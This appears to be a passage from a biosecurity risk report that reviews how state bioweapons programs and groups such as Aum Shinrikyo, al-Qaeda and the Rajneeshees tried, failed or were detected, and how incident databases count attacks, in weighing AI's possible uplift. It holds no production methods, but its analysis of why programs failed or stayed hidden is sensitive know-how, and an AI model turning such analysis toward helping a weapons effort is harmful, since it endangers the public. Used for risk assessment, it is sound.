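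Israeli and American agencies had begun warning of a program in the late 1980s, and just before the war the CIA reported that Iraq had deployed biological weapons. That was correct. But experts who saw the intelligence had serious doubts about it, and one called it "a fantasy in some way." The bombing campaign offers an unusual check on how much the agencies knew, because they had to pick targets:

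- They correctly identified two sites in the program, Salman Pak and Al Taji.
- They missed Al Hakam, an isolated and heavily guarded complex in the desert, as well as a civilian vaccine plant that made agent for the program.
- They wrongly labelled two other sites as production plants, and coalition aircraft also destroyed an infant-formula factory that had no part in the program.
- Aircraft hit 19 storage bunkers but none of the places where Iraq had put its filled weapons.

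So the agencies were right that a program existed and had produced weapons, while knowing little about where it was.

After the war, the United Nations sent a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's prohibited weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological arsenal in 1991 but kept Al Hakam and disguised it as a civilian plant. Scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Some inspectors could tell from their first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. Proving it took four more years, even though they could visit sites, question staff and order photographs from American spy planes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons, but not that it had filled weapons with them. It conceded that only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the program, defected to Jordan on 7 August.

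### South Africa and Rhodesia

South Africa's program, Project Coast, began in 1981. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it through front companies. The American and British governments protested privately about the program in 1994. In 1998 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, heard public testimony about Project Coast. Much of the testimony concerned poisons for killing individual opponents. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

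Rhodesia's program was smaller and more lethal. The white-minority government was fighting a guerrilla war, and Robert Symington, an anatomy professor, proposed using chemical and biological weapons in it. The government's top leaders approved the work, and Symington recruited medical and veterinary students. Turner (2025) reports in *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* that human experiments allegedly began as early as 1975 and that the program killed hundreds to thousands of guerrillas, mostly with chemical poisons. The program does not count as a mass-casualty attack because these deaths were spread over several years, but it achieved its founders' aims with very few resources.

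Rhodesia's program may also have been blamed for an epidemic it didn't cause. From 1978 to 1980, the country had the largest confirmed anthrax epidemic on record, with more than 10,000 reported human cases. In 1992 the physician Meryl Nass argued that someone had started it deliberately. The disease skipped whole districts, hardly touched white-owned farms, and apparently infected no white people, and former officers later talked of using anthrax. Turner judges a natural outbreak more likely, made worse by hunger and the wartime breakdown of services. The question remains open, because investigators have never had evidence comparable to that from Sverdlovsk, where they could test the official story against the wind and the victims' addresses.

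### How long each program stayed hidden

| Program | Start | First outside suspicion | Proof | From start to proof | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1973 | 1975, much stronger from 1979–80 | 1989 in secret, 1992 in public | 16 to 19 years | A defector, then a new government |
| Iraq | 1974 | Late 1980s | 1995 | 21 years | UN inspectors, then a defector |
| South Africa | 1981 | By 1994 | 1998 | 17 years | Public hearings after a change of government |
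| Rhodesia | About 1975 | During the war | By 2002 | Up to 27 years | Former officers, after the state's fall |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. The date of the Soviet admission comes from Russian officials' own statements, and UN inspectors corroborated Iraq's starting date in 1995, according to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005). The entry for Rhodesia gives the date of a United Nations report that drew on an interview with a former officer, and no court or inspectorate has ever examined the case. The length of each lag also depends on the starting point chosen. The Soviet program was publicly admitted 46 years after 1946, the year the deputy foreign minister gave for its start. Iraq's lag is 12 years if counted from the program's restart in 1983.

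Suspicion usually came well before proof. American officials were making allegations about the Soviet program by 1975, about two years after Biopreparat was founded, but took another fourteen years to confirm them. A government that waits for proof will therefore usually act late, though if it acts on suspicion it will sometimes be responding to a false alarm.

In all four cases, insiders supplied much of the decisive evidence, usually after a war, a change of government or a political opening. AI could therefore delay discovery if it let a program manage with fewer specialists, because fewer people could betray it. The histories only weakly support this, since the Soviet program employed 65,000 people and still went sixteen years without a senior defector.

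Late discovery proves that a program can stay hidden for a long time, but not that many are hidden now.

### The weapons Iraq did not have

Eight years after Iraq's admission, the United States and Britain went to war partly over biological weapons that did not exist. UNSCOM had destroyed Al Hakam in 1996, but inspectors left Iraq in 1998 still unsatisfied. Davis wrote in 1999 that UNSCOM had "no confidence" that Iraq had given up its program.

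In September 2002 the British government published a dossier asserting that Iraq could produce biological agents within weeks and had mobile laboratories. It also claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, a claim based on one uncorroborated source. American intelligence agencies went further that year, stating with "high confidence" that Iraq's program was active, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war, and describing a fleet of mobile production units. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, made those units a central part of his case for war at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous November, had found no evidence of the units by the time the invasion began in March.

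After the invasion, American officials announced that they had found two of the trailers. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded that Iraq had built them to make hydrogen for weather balloons. It found no credible evidence of mobile weapons units and confirmed that Iraq had no active biological weapons program. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that the claim about mobile units had depended on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had handled him, and the CIA didn't question him directly until 2004. In 2011 he told a British newspaper that he had made the story up.

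This failure was understandable. Iraq had hidden a real program from inspectors for four years, so when inspectors later found nothing, many officials concluded that Iraq had become better at hiding its program. But if officials treat both finding evidence and finding none as signs of a secret program, no inspection can show that a country has stopped.

The defectors Pasechnik and Curveball both described a large hidden program, but Pasechnik was telling the truth and Curveball was lying. Visits to the Soviet sites and later defectors supported Pasechnik's account. Nothing comparable supported Curveball's, yet the agencies still expressed high confidence.

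Iraq was probably not the only false alarm. Leitenberg found that official American estimates of how many states had offensive biological programs peaked at 13 in mid-2001 and had fallen by a quarter to a third by 2005. The historian Seth Carus retrospectively counted 15 national programs between 1915 and the end of the Cold War. Most were short-lived, and only five to eight were active at any one time during the Cold War. *Biological Weapons in the 'Shadow War'* (Cross, 2021) reports those figures. The two counts cover different years and may use different definitions, so they don't prove that the official list was too long, but they do show that adding every suspected program to the known ones would be a poor way to correct for secrecy.

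### Whether nuclear programs come to light sooner

South Africa had both nuclear and biological programs, so comparing them helps test whether the large plants that nuclear weapons need expose a program sooner. The country decided to develop a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. Suspicion thus took three years, compared with perhaps thirteen for Project Coast. But proof took nineteen, until President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six weapons and dismantled them. Iran began developing uranium centrifuges in 1985, and an exile group exposed its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, in August 2002, seventeen years after the program began but about two years after construction started at the site. Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. These cases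 suggest that outsiders find large nuclear sites within a few years and so become suspicious sooner, but that the earlier research and the resulting weapons can stay secret about as long as a biological program.

### What the programs achieved

States with money and staff did produce biological weapons. The American government concluded in January 1993 that the Soviet program had been "massive" and included production, weaponisation and stockpiling. A Russian general said in 1992 that there had been no stockpiles, because such weapons don't keep for long, but he did not deny the offensive work. Smithson describes Soviet plants that kept some weapons filled and ready, and missiles assigned to carry them.

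Iraq got much less for its effort. It had weapons ready seven years after it restarted the program, but they would probably have worked badly, and UNSCOM's inspectors concluded that Iraq was still years from mastering the technology. The commander of the missile force thought the biological warheads were useful for terror but not for fighting. Still, "failure" doesn't describe any of the four programs well. Their results ranged from Soviet strategic weapons to poisons that Rhodesian agents used against guerrillas.

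AI could add more to some programs in this range than to others. The Soviet Union already had the weapons it wanted, so AI could have done little to raise its chance of getting them. A government like Iraq's in the 1980s, with strong motives, a few hundred staff and mediocre results, would have had much more to gain. The record is little guide to what people without a state behind them could do, because even the modest Iraqi effort could take over civilian factories and buy equipment through government ministries.

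Difficulty also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union and Iraq never used their biological weapons in war. Soviet doctrine reserved them for a total war, which never came. Saddam chose Israeli and Saudi cities as targets in January 1991, and planned to retaliate with biological weapons if the coalition used unconventional weapons first. His restraint can't have come from moral objections, since he had already used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. He may also have been less restrained than he seemed, since the CIA later reported that Iraq had planned a biological air attack on Riyadh and cancelled it after the conventional raid meant to precede it failed.

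Cross, a former American intelligence officer, finds the same pattern more widely. Almost every government that had biological weapons regarded them as a deterrent, and most renounced first use. Japan attacked China with plague during the Second World War, but China could not retaliate in kind. Cross argues that advanced conventional weapons have since removed most of the military reason for large biological attacks, and that the remaining danger is mainly assassination and sabotage. His argument about motives is persuasive for governments that can afford modern weapons, but his estimate of what governments are doing today is less certain, because he himself calls intelligence agencies' record of finding biological programs "dismal."

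### Programs that governments suspect today

The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs and are violating the Convention. Its April 2025 compliance report covers events in 2024. It defines a program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for use as weapons, so a state can have one without a stockpile. The findings differ considerably by country:

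- **Russia.** The department concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and now has a program able to produce and deploy weapons. As evidence it cites Russia's refusal to account fully for the past, and costly renovations at a military institute that once worked on viral weapons.
- **North Korea.** The department assesses that the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and now runs a dedicated national program.
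- **Iran.** Here it makes a weaker claim, that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research and could turn legitimate work to weapons if its leaders ordered it. It doesn't know whether they have given such a directive.
- **China.** The department is concerned about military research on toxins. It also believes that China ran an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which Beijing has never acknowledged.

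If the department is right about China, that program lasted more than thirty years, and outsiders have still not proved it publicly. The table of detection lags therefore excludes it, so the true average may be longer than the table shows.

The unclassified text gives conclusions and little of the intelligence behind them. Russia rejects such findings, and its foreign ministry complained that the 2021 edition lacked "any conclusive evidence," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The case against Russia is still stronger than the 2002 case against Iraq in one respect, because Russia inherited an enormous program and has never let outsiders into its main military biological sites. But past deception and a lack of outside access also made the false claims about Iraq believable. The finding is good reason to take the possibility of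 a current Russian program seriously, but it falls short of the proof that eventually settled the Soviet and Iraqi cases.

The State Department mentions AI once in its biological findings. It judges that China is "probably" capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but it does not report that China has done so. Evidence of what state-linked users ask chatbots has to come from the companies that run them.

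## Groups and individuals who tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, ran the largest known biological weapons program outside any government. Some writers cite it as proof that terrorists can't make such weapons, and others as proof that a determined group will keep trying until it kills people. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), is the fullest account. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team began interviewing the cult's imprisoned leaders in 2008, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, notes in the summary *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about biological weapons before. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Japan executed the cult's founder and twelve followers in 2018, so researchers can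 no longer interview some of the best witnesses.

### A rich cult with scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Estimates of its wealth run as high as $1.5 billion. Its recruits included scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. Former members said about 100 recruits came from Japan's armed forces, while the forces admitted to 20.

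Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research on viruses, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in the inner circle of the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

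Aum became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower died by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year, members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for those involved to leave. In 1990 the cult spent millions on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. After the election, Asahara set out to start the apocalypse he had been predicting since 1985.

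Some of Aum's other projects make it hard to treat the cult as a typical terrorist group. Members researched earthquake machines and imagined mirrors several miles wide that would focus sunlight from space. They also looked into nuclear weapons but gave up on them.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

In early 1990, the cult released what it believed was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the attacks.

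That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the Danzig study, the study called Japanese policing of the cult "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programs several times.

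The biological program resumed in 1992, this time with anthrax. *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (Olson, 1999) describes a supposed medical mission to Zaire in 1993, on which Asahara and 16 doctors and nurses hoped to learn about Ebola. That June, the cult tried botulinum toxin again in central Tokyo, around the time of the crown prince's wedding. It also released anthrax bacteria that summer from its building in Kameido, a residential part of the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took a sample.

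The sample then went untested for years. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, report that laboratory tests from 1999 to 2001 found anthrax bacteria in it. A 1999 search of past medical cases found nobody who had caught the disease. The police had held physical evidence of a biological attack for about six years before a laboratory confirmed it, much as American agencies held satellite images of Sverdlovsk for months without understanding what they showed. Dozens of deaths gave outsiders a reason to look again at Sverdlovsk, but there were no patients in Kameido, and nothing prompted anyone to test the sample until the cult had killed people by other means.

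### The attacks that killed

Aum worked on both biological and chemical weapons but eventually relied on the chemical ones. In April 1993 Asahara began to mention the nerve agent sarin in his sermons. A year later, a group of lawyers who opposed the cult reported those sermons to the police, who did little.

In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but eight people living nearby died. Some sources count seven deaths because the eighth victim, a woman who never recovered, died in 2008. For months after the attack, the police suspected her husband, who had been the first to call for help.

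On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyō members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. They killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study: Terror Cults' Persistence Key to WMD Attack*. The cult's leaders had learned that police were planning to raid their properties, and acted first. The raids came two days later. Police arrested Asahara on 16 May, and senior members began confessing that month, according to World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. They also revealed that the cult had killed a man in Osaka with another nerve agent the previous December, which doctors had not recognised as murder.

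### How much one failure can prove

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be considerably harder than people had assumed, because Aum failed at it despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the subway attack, which it says showed how easily a small group with limited means can wage chemical warfare. The two accounts are compatible because one is about biological weapons and the other about chemical ones, but "limited means" is a strange description of a group with Aum's resources.

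Aum failed despite having money, members with degrees and several years to work, which suggests that the task is hard. Bleek considers the failure "over determined" because if the cult had cleared any one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. But he also thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work, and that a later group might be less inept. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare several well-funded groups, some competent and some not, and only one group of this size is on record.

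Even taken at face value, one failure is weak evidence about the success rate. Suppose someone thinks an effort like Aum's is equally likely to have a 50% or a 5% chance of success (both figures are invented). Failure is 50% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, so after learning that Aum failed, this person should favour the lower figure by about 66 to 34. The cult made several biological attacks, but they weren't independent tests, because the same few people made them and could repeat the same mistakes.

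Investigators learned about Aum's biological attacks because the cult had killed people with sarin. If Aum had disbanded at the end of 1993, its attempts to kill thousands of people in Tokyo might have left no trace beyond an untested police sample and some complaints about a smell. Other groups may have failed just as quietly and never done anything later that led the police to investigate. We can't estimate from Aum's case how many such groups there were.

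Aum failed to make a biological weapon, but it made a chemical weapon that could injure thousands and used it on the Tokyo subway. Judging the case only by the biological program would therefore be misleading. The Danzig study, as quoted by Fox News, gives a rule of thumb that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. If that is roughly right, a persistent group that finds one weapon too difficult will turn to an easier one, and the difficulty reduces harm only by the difference between the two. For the worst biological attacks, that difference could be enormous.

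Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a group can fire many empty chambers before it reaches a loaded one. The comparison captures the cult's persistence well, but it leaves out the number of chambers, which the argument over AI depends on.

*Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how Aum Shinrikyo became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism in security policy and military training manuals. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the cult's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. They had treated an extremely unusual group as the first of many. About three decades after the subway attack, no other terrorist group has done anything comparable in a peacetime city.

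### Al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, told an interviewer in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction to defend Muslims was a religious duty. His deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, took charge of the biological work. Al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. A journalist later found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

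Bleek reports that Asahara, after his own program had failed repeatedly, decided that Americans were exaggerating the danger to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Similar public warnings had apparently encouraged al-Qaeda to start its program, so the rate of attempts can depend partly on how easy people believe the weapons are to make, whether or not they are right.

Al-Qaeda's program was much smaller than Aum's. The memo and related files mention a start-up budget of a few thousand dollars. The group first recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and then Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had earned a science degree in California. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar, Afghanistan. The American invasion in October 2001 ended the work.

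*Anthrax revisited*, a review of the disease's history as a weapon, dates al-Qaeda's alleged interest in anthrax to the mid-1990s and reports that American officials in Afghanistan concluded in late 2001 that the effort had failed. But the program that the documents describe had run for only about two years when soldiers stopped it. Medical researchers would call such a case *censored*, like a patient who leaves a trial after two months, because observation ended before anyone could tell whether the attempt would work. Al-Qaeda's program therefore doesn't belong in the same category as that of Aum, which tried for years without success.

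The invasion also showed that intelligence agencies had underestimated al-Qaeda's biological program. The presidential commission that exposed Curveball's false claims about Iraq reported in 2005 that the program had been extensive, well organised and further along than the agencies had believed, though it did not find that the group had a working weapon. The same agencies therefore overestimated Iraq's biological program and underestimated al-Qaeda's within about a year of each other. The search of al-Qaeda's abandoned houses and laboratories corrected the underestimate, but it would have been impossible if the group had been based somewhere American troops could not enter.

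Al-Qaeda's commitment to such weapons is harder to judge than bin Laden's statement suggests. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoir that al-Qaeda planned a chemical attack on the New York subway in 2003 and that al-Zawahiri called it off "for something better." Nobody has established what he meant. If the account is accurate, the group's leaders chose not to carry out an attack they were preparing, for reasons unrelated to technical ability.

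### Islamic State

Islamic State had advantages that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked. From June 2014 it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, and it held Mosul, including its university laboratories, for more than two years. One of its leading weapons specialists had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons program. An American air strike killed him in January 2015.

Islamic State used chlorine and sulphur mustard, both of which armies had used in the First World War. International investigators concluded in August 2016 that it had fired mustard agent at the Syrian town of Marea a year earlier. In March 2016 a chemical attack on the Iraqi town of Taza injured hundreds of people and killed a few, including a small girl. The group killed thousands of people with guns and bombs in the same years.

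Outsiders learned about the chemical attacks quickly because opposing soldiers and local doctors saw the injuries. They learned about the group's other weapons work more slowly. In 2014 a document about biological weapons was found on a captured laptop that had belonged to a Tunisian member. After the group lost its territory, United Nations investigators collected evidence that it had tested chemical and biological agents on prisoners, and later reporting described plans for chemical attacks in Europe. Nobody has documented a biological attack by the group that harmed the public.

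Islamic State's failure to develop biological weapons is probably better evidence that they are hard to make than Aum's failure, because Islamic State had territory, a large income and at least one experienced specialist. But it is also good evidence that few people want such weapons. A group fighting for land could use a truck bomb the same week, and a contagious disease would have spread among the people it ruled. The record doesn't show how hard Islamic State tried to develop biological weapons, so we can't tell which explanation matters more.

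### The Rajneeshee food poisoning

Two smaller attacks did cause illness, and neither seems to have been meant to kill large numbers of people. In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and fell out with their neighbours. In autumn 1984, several of its leaders contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports 751 infections and 45 hospitalisations, with no deaths. The leaders planned to keep residents at home on election day so that their own candidates would win. They treated the restaurant attacks as a trial, but dropped the plan before the vote.

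Health officials investigated the outbreak at length and blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Many residents suspected the commune from the start. In February 1985 James Weaver, a congressman from another part of Oregon, accused the commune in a House speech, but he had no proof. In September 1985 Rajneesh accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, at a press conference, just after she had left the country. Investigators then searched the commune and found a matching strain. Sheela and a nurse who had worked with her later pleaded guilty.

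More than 700 people fell ill in one small town, trained investigators studied the outbreak, and a member of Congress named the culprits, but officials still took about a year to recognize it as an attack. They did so only because the group's leaders quarrelled. Otherwise, the outbreak would probably have stayed in the records as an accident. This is one of the few documented cases in which a biological attack that harmed people passed for a natural event, and it makes a hidden *successful* attack more than a theoretical possibility. It is weaker evidence about attacks that kill, since investigators would presumably look much harder at a town with 700 deaths.

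### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were postmarked 18 September and 9 October. Several people who had handled the first batch developed symptoms in September, but their doctors attributed them to other causes. On 4 October doctors in Florida confirmed anthrax in Robert Stevens, a photo editor, who died the next day. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first suggested that Stevens might have caught it outdoors. Within about ten days, further cases and the discovery of the letters had ruled that out.

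Recognising the attack therefore took less than a month, but finding a suspect took years. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. By 2008 it was preparing a case against Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself that July, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

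Ivins is best described as the suspected sender of the anthrax. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* treats his guilt as settled, but no court ever tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax had come from.

*Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, 2003) describes the investigation into the death of a 61-year-old hospital employee from anthrax on 31 October 2001. Investigators interviewed her contacts, retraced her journeys on public transport and took samples from her home and workplace. They never established how she had been exposed, even though the whole country was by then looking for anthrax.

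If the FBI was right about Ivins, he is the clearest example of a lone individual with the skill to make a dangerous biological weapon. But he seems not to have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Two of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and all of those that investigators recovered announced that an attack was under way. The FBI thought he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. Aum, by contrast, wanted to kill thousands but lacked the skill. Both cases fit Karnofsky's picture, in which there is little overlap between the people who are able to make such weapons and the people who want to kill on that scale. This is weak evidence, because two cases can fit almost any pattern, and Ivins's motive is only a theory that investigators held about a man who is now dead.

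### How long each effort stayed hidden

| Effort | Duration | First outside suspicion | Recognition or proof | Known harm | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | 1990–95, with interruptions | Complaints about a smell, 1993 | From 1995; laboratory proof 1999–2001 | None | Investigation of the sarin attacks |
| Aum, chemical | About 1993–95 | April 1994 | March to May 1995 | More than 20 dead, thousands injured | Police raids and confessions |
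| Al-Qaeda, biological | 1999–2001, perhaps earlier | Late 1990s | Late 2001 | None | Documents and sites found after an invasion |
| Islamic State, chemical | About 2014–17 | Within weeks of the first attacks | From 2016 | Few deaths, hundreds injured | Victims, then international investigators |
| Rajneeshee leaders | Several months in 1984 | Autumn 1984 | Autumn 1985 | 751 ill | A quarrel among the leaders |
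| Anthrax letters | Probably weeks | Early October 2001 | October 2001; suspect named 2008 | 5 dead, 17 ill | Diagnosis, and the letters themselves |

The lags are much shorter than the 16 to 27 years for state programs. This may be because four of the six efforts harmed people, and an attack starts an investigation in a way that a secret stockpile does not. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that groups are easier to catch. Of the two efforts that harmed nobody, one came to light through a different crime and the other through a war. The table would not include a group that gave up quietly in a country nobody invaded.

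### Why the efforts failed

Published explanations of these failures fall into five broad classes. They overlap, and investigators still disagree about how much each contributed.

| Class of failure | Where the record suggests it |
|---|---|
| Wrong information | Aum's members believed that harmless material was a weapon |
| Lack of skill | Aum's lead biologist had trained in a neighbouring field; al-Qaeda depended on one or two recruits |
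| Poor management | Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress and ignored signs that the work was failing |
| Secrecy and haste | Aum dismantled facilities out of fear and hurried the subway attack; al-Qaeda had about two years |
| Change of aim | Aum turned to chemical weapons; the Rajneeshee leaders dropped their plan; al-Qaeda reportedly cancelled a chemical attack |

Management may be the most underrated of these obstacles. Aum's top leaders ran the weapons programs personally, and CNAS reports that they exaggerated their results to win Asahara's favour. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to the weapons stayed healthy, which suggested the weapons didn't work, but the attacks went ahead. State programs can have the same problem. Few outsiders can correct it when everyone involved is sworn to secrecy.

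Secrecy caused problems for weapons programs even when the police were not looking for them. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programs, and the 1990 arrests support his view. Officers investigating a land deal shut down two weapons programs they did not know about. The end of Al-Qaeda's program does not fit any of the five classes, because an army stopped it from outside. The same is partly true of Islamic State's program.

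### Whether better advice would have changed the outcome

The argument that AI would have helped Aum starts from the cult's persistence. Aum had money, staff, buildings and years to work, and it kept returning to biological weapons after each disappointment. It lacked someone who knew the subject and would report honestly on the work. Hiring such a person would have meant trusting an outsider, and al-Qaeda's search for scientists shows how few suitable people were available. A capable AI system could fill part of that role without the risk that a recruit would talk. Danzig warned in 2011 that advances in biology and smaller chemical equipment were already making it easier for small groups to build weapons that could kill thousands.

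Bleek's account supports the opposite view. If the cult faced several obstacles, correcting one mistake would have brought it to the next. He stresses that working with living organisms takes practical skill. Danzig made a similar point when he contrasted chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe, with biology, where people need "a hands-on feel." How far such skill can be taught without a teacher in the room is disputed. Good advice also would not have helped leaders who ignored the evidence. People who told Asahara what he wanted to hear might have slanted an AI system's answers to please him too.

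Righetti notes that experts remain split in much the same way over future AI systems, with some expecting them to let more terrorists make biological weapons and others regarding the discussion as speculative. Aum's history can't settle this disagreement, but it does narrow it. Advice helps most with wrong information and to some extent with lack of skill, but much less with bad management or a police raid. The case for worrying about advice is therefore stronger for a patient, well-run organisation than for Aum, and no such organisation outside a government appears in the public record.

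Aum made the chemical weapon sarin without AI, so better advice could not have raised its chance of obtaining a nerve agent by much, though it might have changed how soon the cult made it or how many people it killed. An honest adviser might have told Asahara in 1990 that his biological program was hopeless, which would have given the cult three more years to work on sarin.

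## What incident databases count and miss

The groups in the case histories drew attention because most of them hurt people or lost a war. To learn how often people try, researchers use databases that also list hundreds of smaller events. The best known come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The totals usually don't measure the number of attempts, and the ratios between them usually don't measure the chance of killing many people, though people often quote them that way.

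### How an event becomes an entry

START builds the Global Terrorism Database from more than a million news articles a day. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), keyword filters reduce these to about 400,000 a month, and software then removes duplicates and looks for reports of terrorism. Staff read 8,000 to 16,000 articles a month and decide which attacks to add. At least one independent, reliable source must document each attack, so the database probably understates terrorism in places where such sources are scarce.

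To be counted, an attack must be deliberate, involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and come from someone other than a state. It must also meet two of three further conditions: a political, economic, religious or social goal, an intention to influence people beyond the immediate victims, and a breach of the rules of legitimate warfare. The attackers must also have been "out the door," on their way to carry it out. This last rule includes a bomb that fails to explode but excludes a group that spends two years failing to grow a pathogen, even if it hoped to kill thousands. The rule probably leaves out more of the history of biological weapons than of bombs, because much of the work on a biological weapon comes before anyone sets out.

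The database also has no entries for 1993, the year Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo. The original records disappeared before START took over the collection, and its staff could find sources for only 15% of that year's estimated attacks.

### Why the totals differ

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that the Global Terrorism Database lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over fifty years. The study gives the share as 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.017%, or one attack in 5,800. The error probably came from adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.00017 without multiplying it by 100. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, about nine in all, and at least half killed nobody. *Going Viral* counted 38 biological attacks in nearly the same data,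 perhaps because it used a different version or classified a few cases differently.

This share describes which weapons terrorists used when they attacked. It doesn't measure how often efforts to use biological weapons succeed, because almost all the incidents in the denominator are bombings, shootings and similar attacks. It also doesn't help determine whether biological attacks are rare because the weapons are hard to make or because few terrorists want them. A bomber may have wanted a biological weapon and found it too hard to make, or may never have considered one.

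Other databases include plots. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced one with 517 events from 1990 to 2017 involving groups or individuals and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weapon was used in 224 of them. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the university's current event database, which covers the same kinds of weapons, and a newer one for crimes without an ideological motive.

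| Database | Period | All events | Biological events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | About 50 years | 209,706 attacks with any weapon | 36 attacks |
| POICN | 1990–2017 | 517 events, 224 uses | Not stated |
| Maryland event database, earlier version | From 1990 | 581 attempts, 263 "successful" | 130 attempts, 26 "successful" |
| Maryland event database, 2025 report | 1990–2024 | 593 events, 284 attacks | About 132 events, 28 attacks |
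| Maryland criminal database | Mostly 2014–2023 | 71 events, 48 attacks | About 29 events, 9 attacks |

A writer can therefore put the number of biological attempts at 28, 36 or 132 and have a source for each figure. Batalis told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" bioattacks in history, which is lower than any of these counts and presumably excludes the trivial cases. START warns against comparing its terrorism database with others because their definitions, sources and methods differ.

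### What "success" means in these tables

Righetti read the Maryland database as recording 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 succeeded, a rate of 45%. The rate is 26% for individuals (21 of 82), 20% for biological weapons (26 of 130) and 21% for individuals seeking biological weapons (10 of 48). Those 48 cases are not a fair sample, and even if they were, there are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%. Righetti warns that such databases tend to overrepresent successes because successes are easier to observe.

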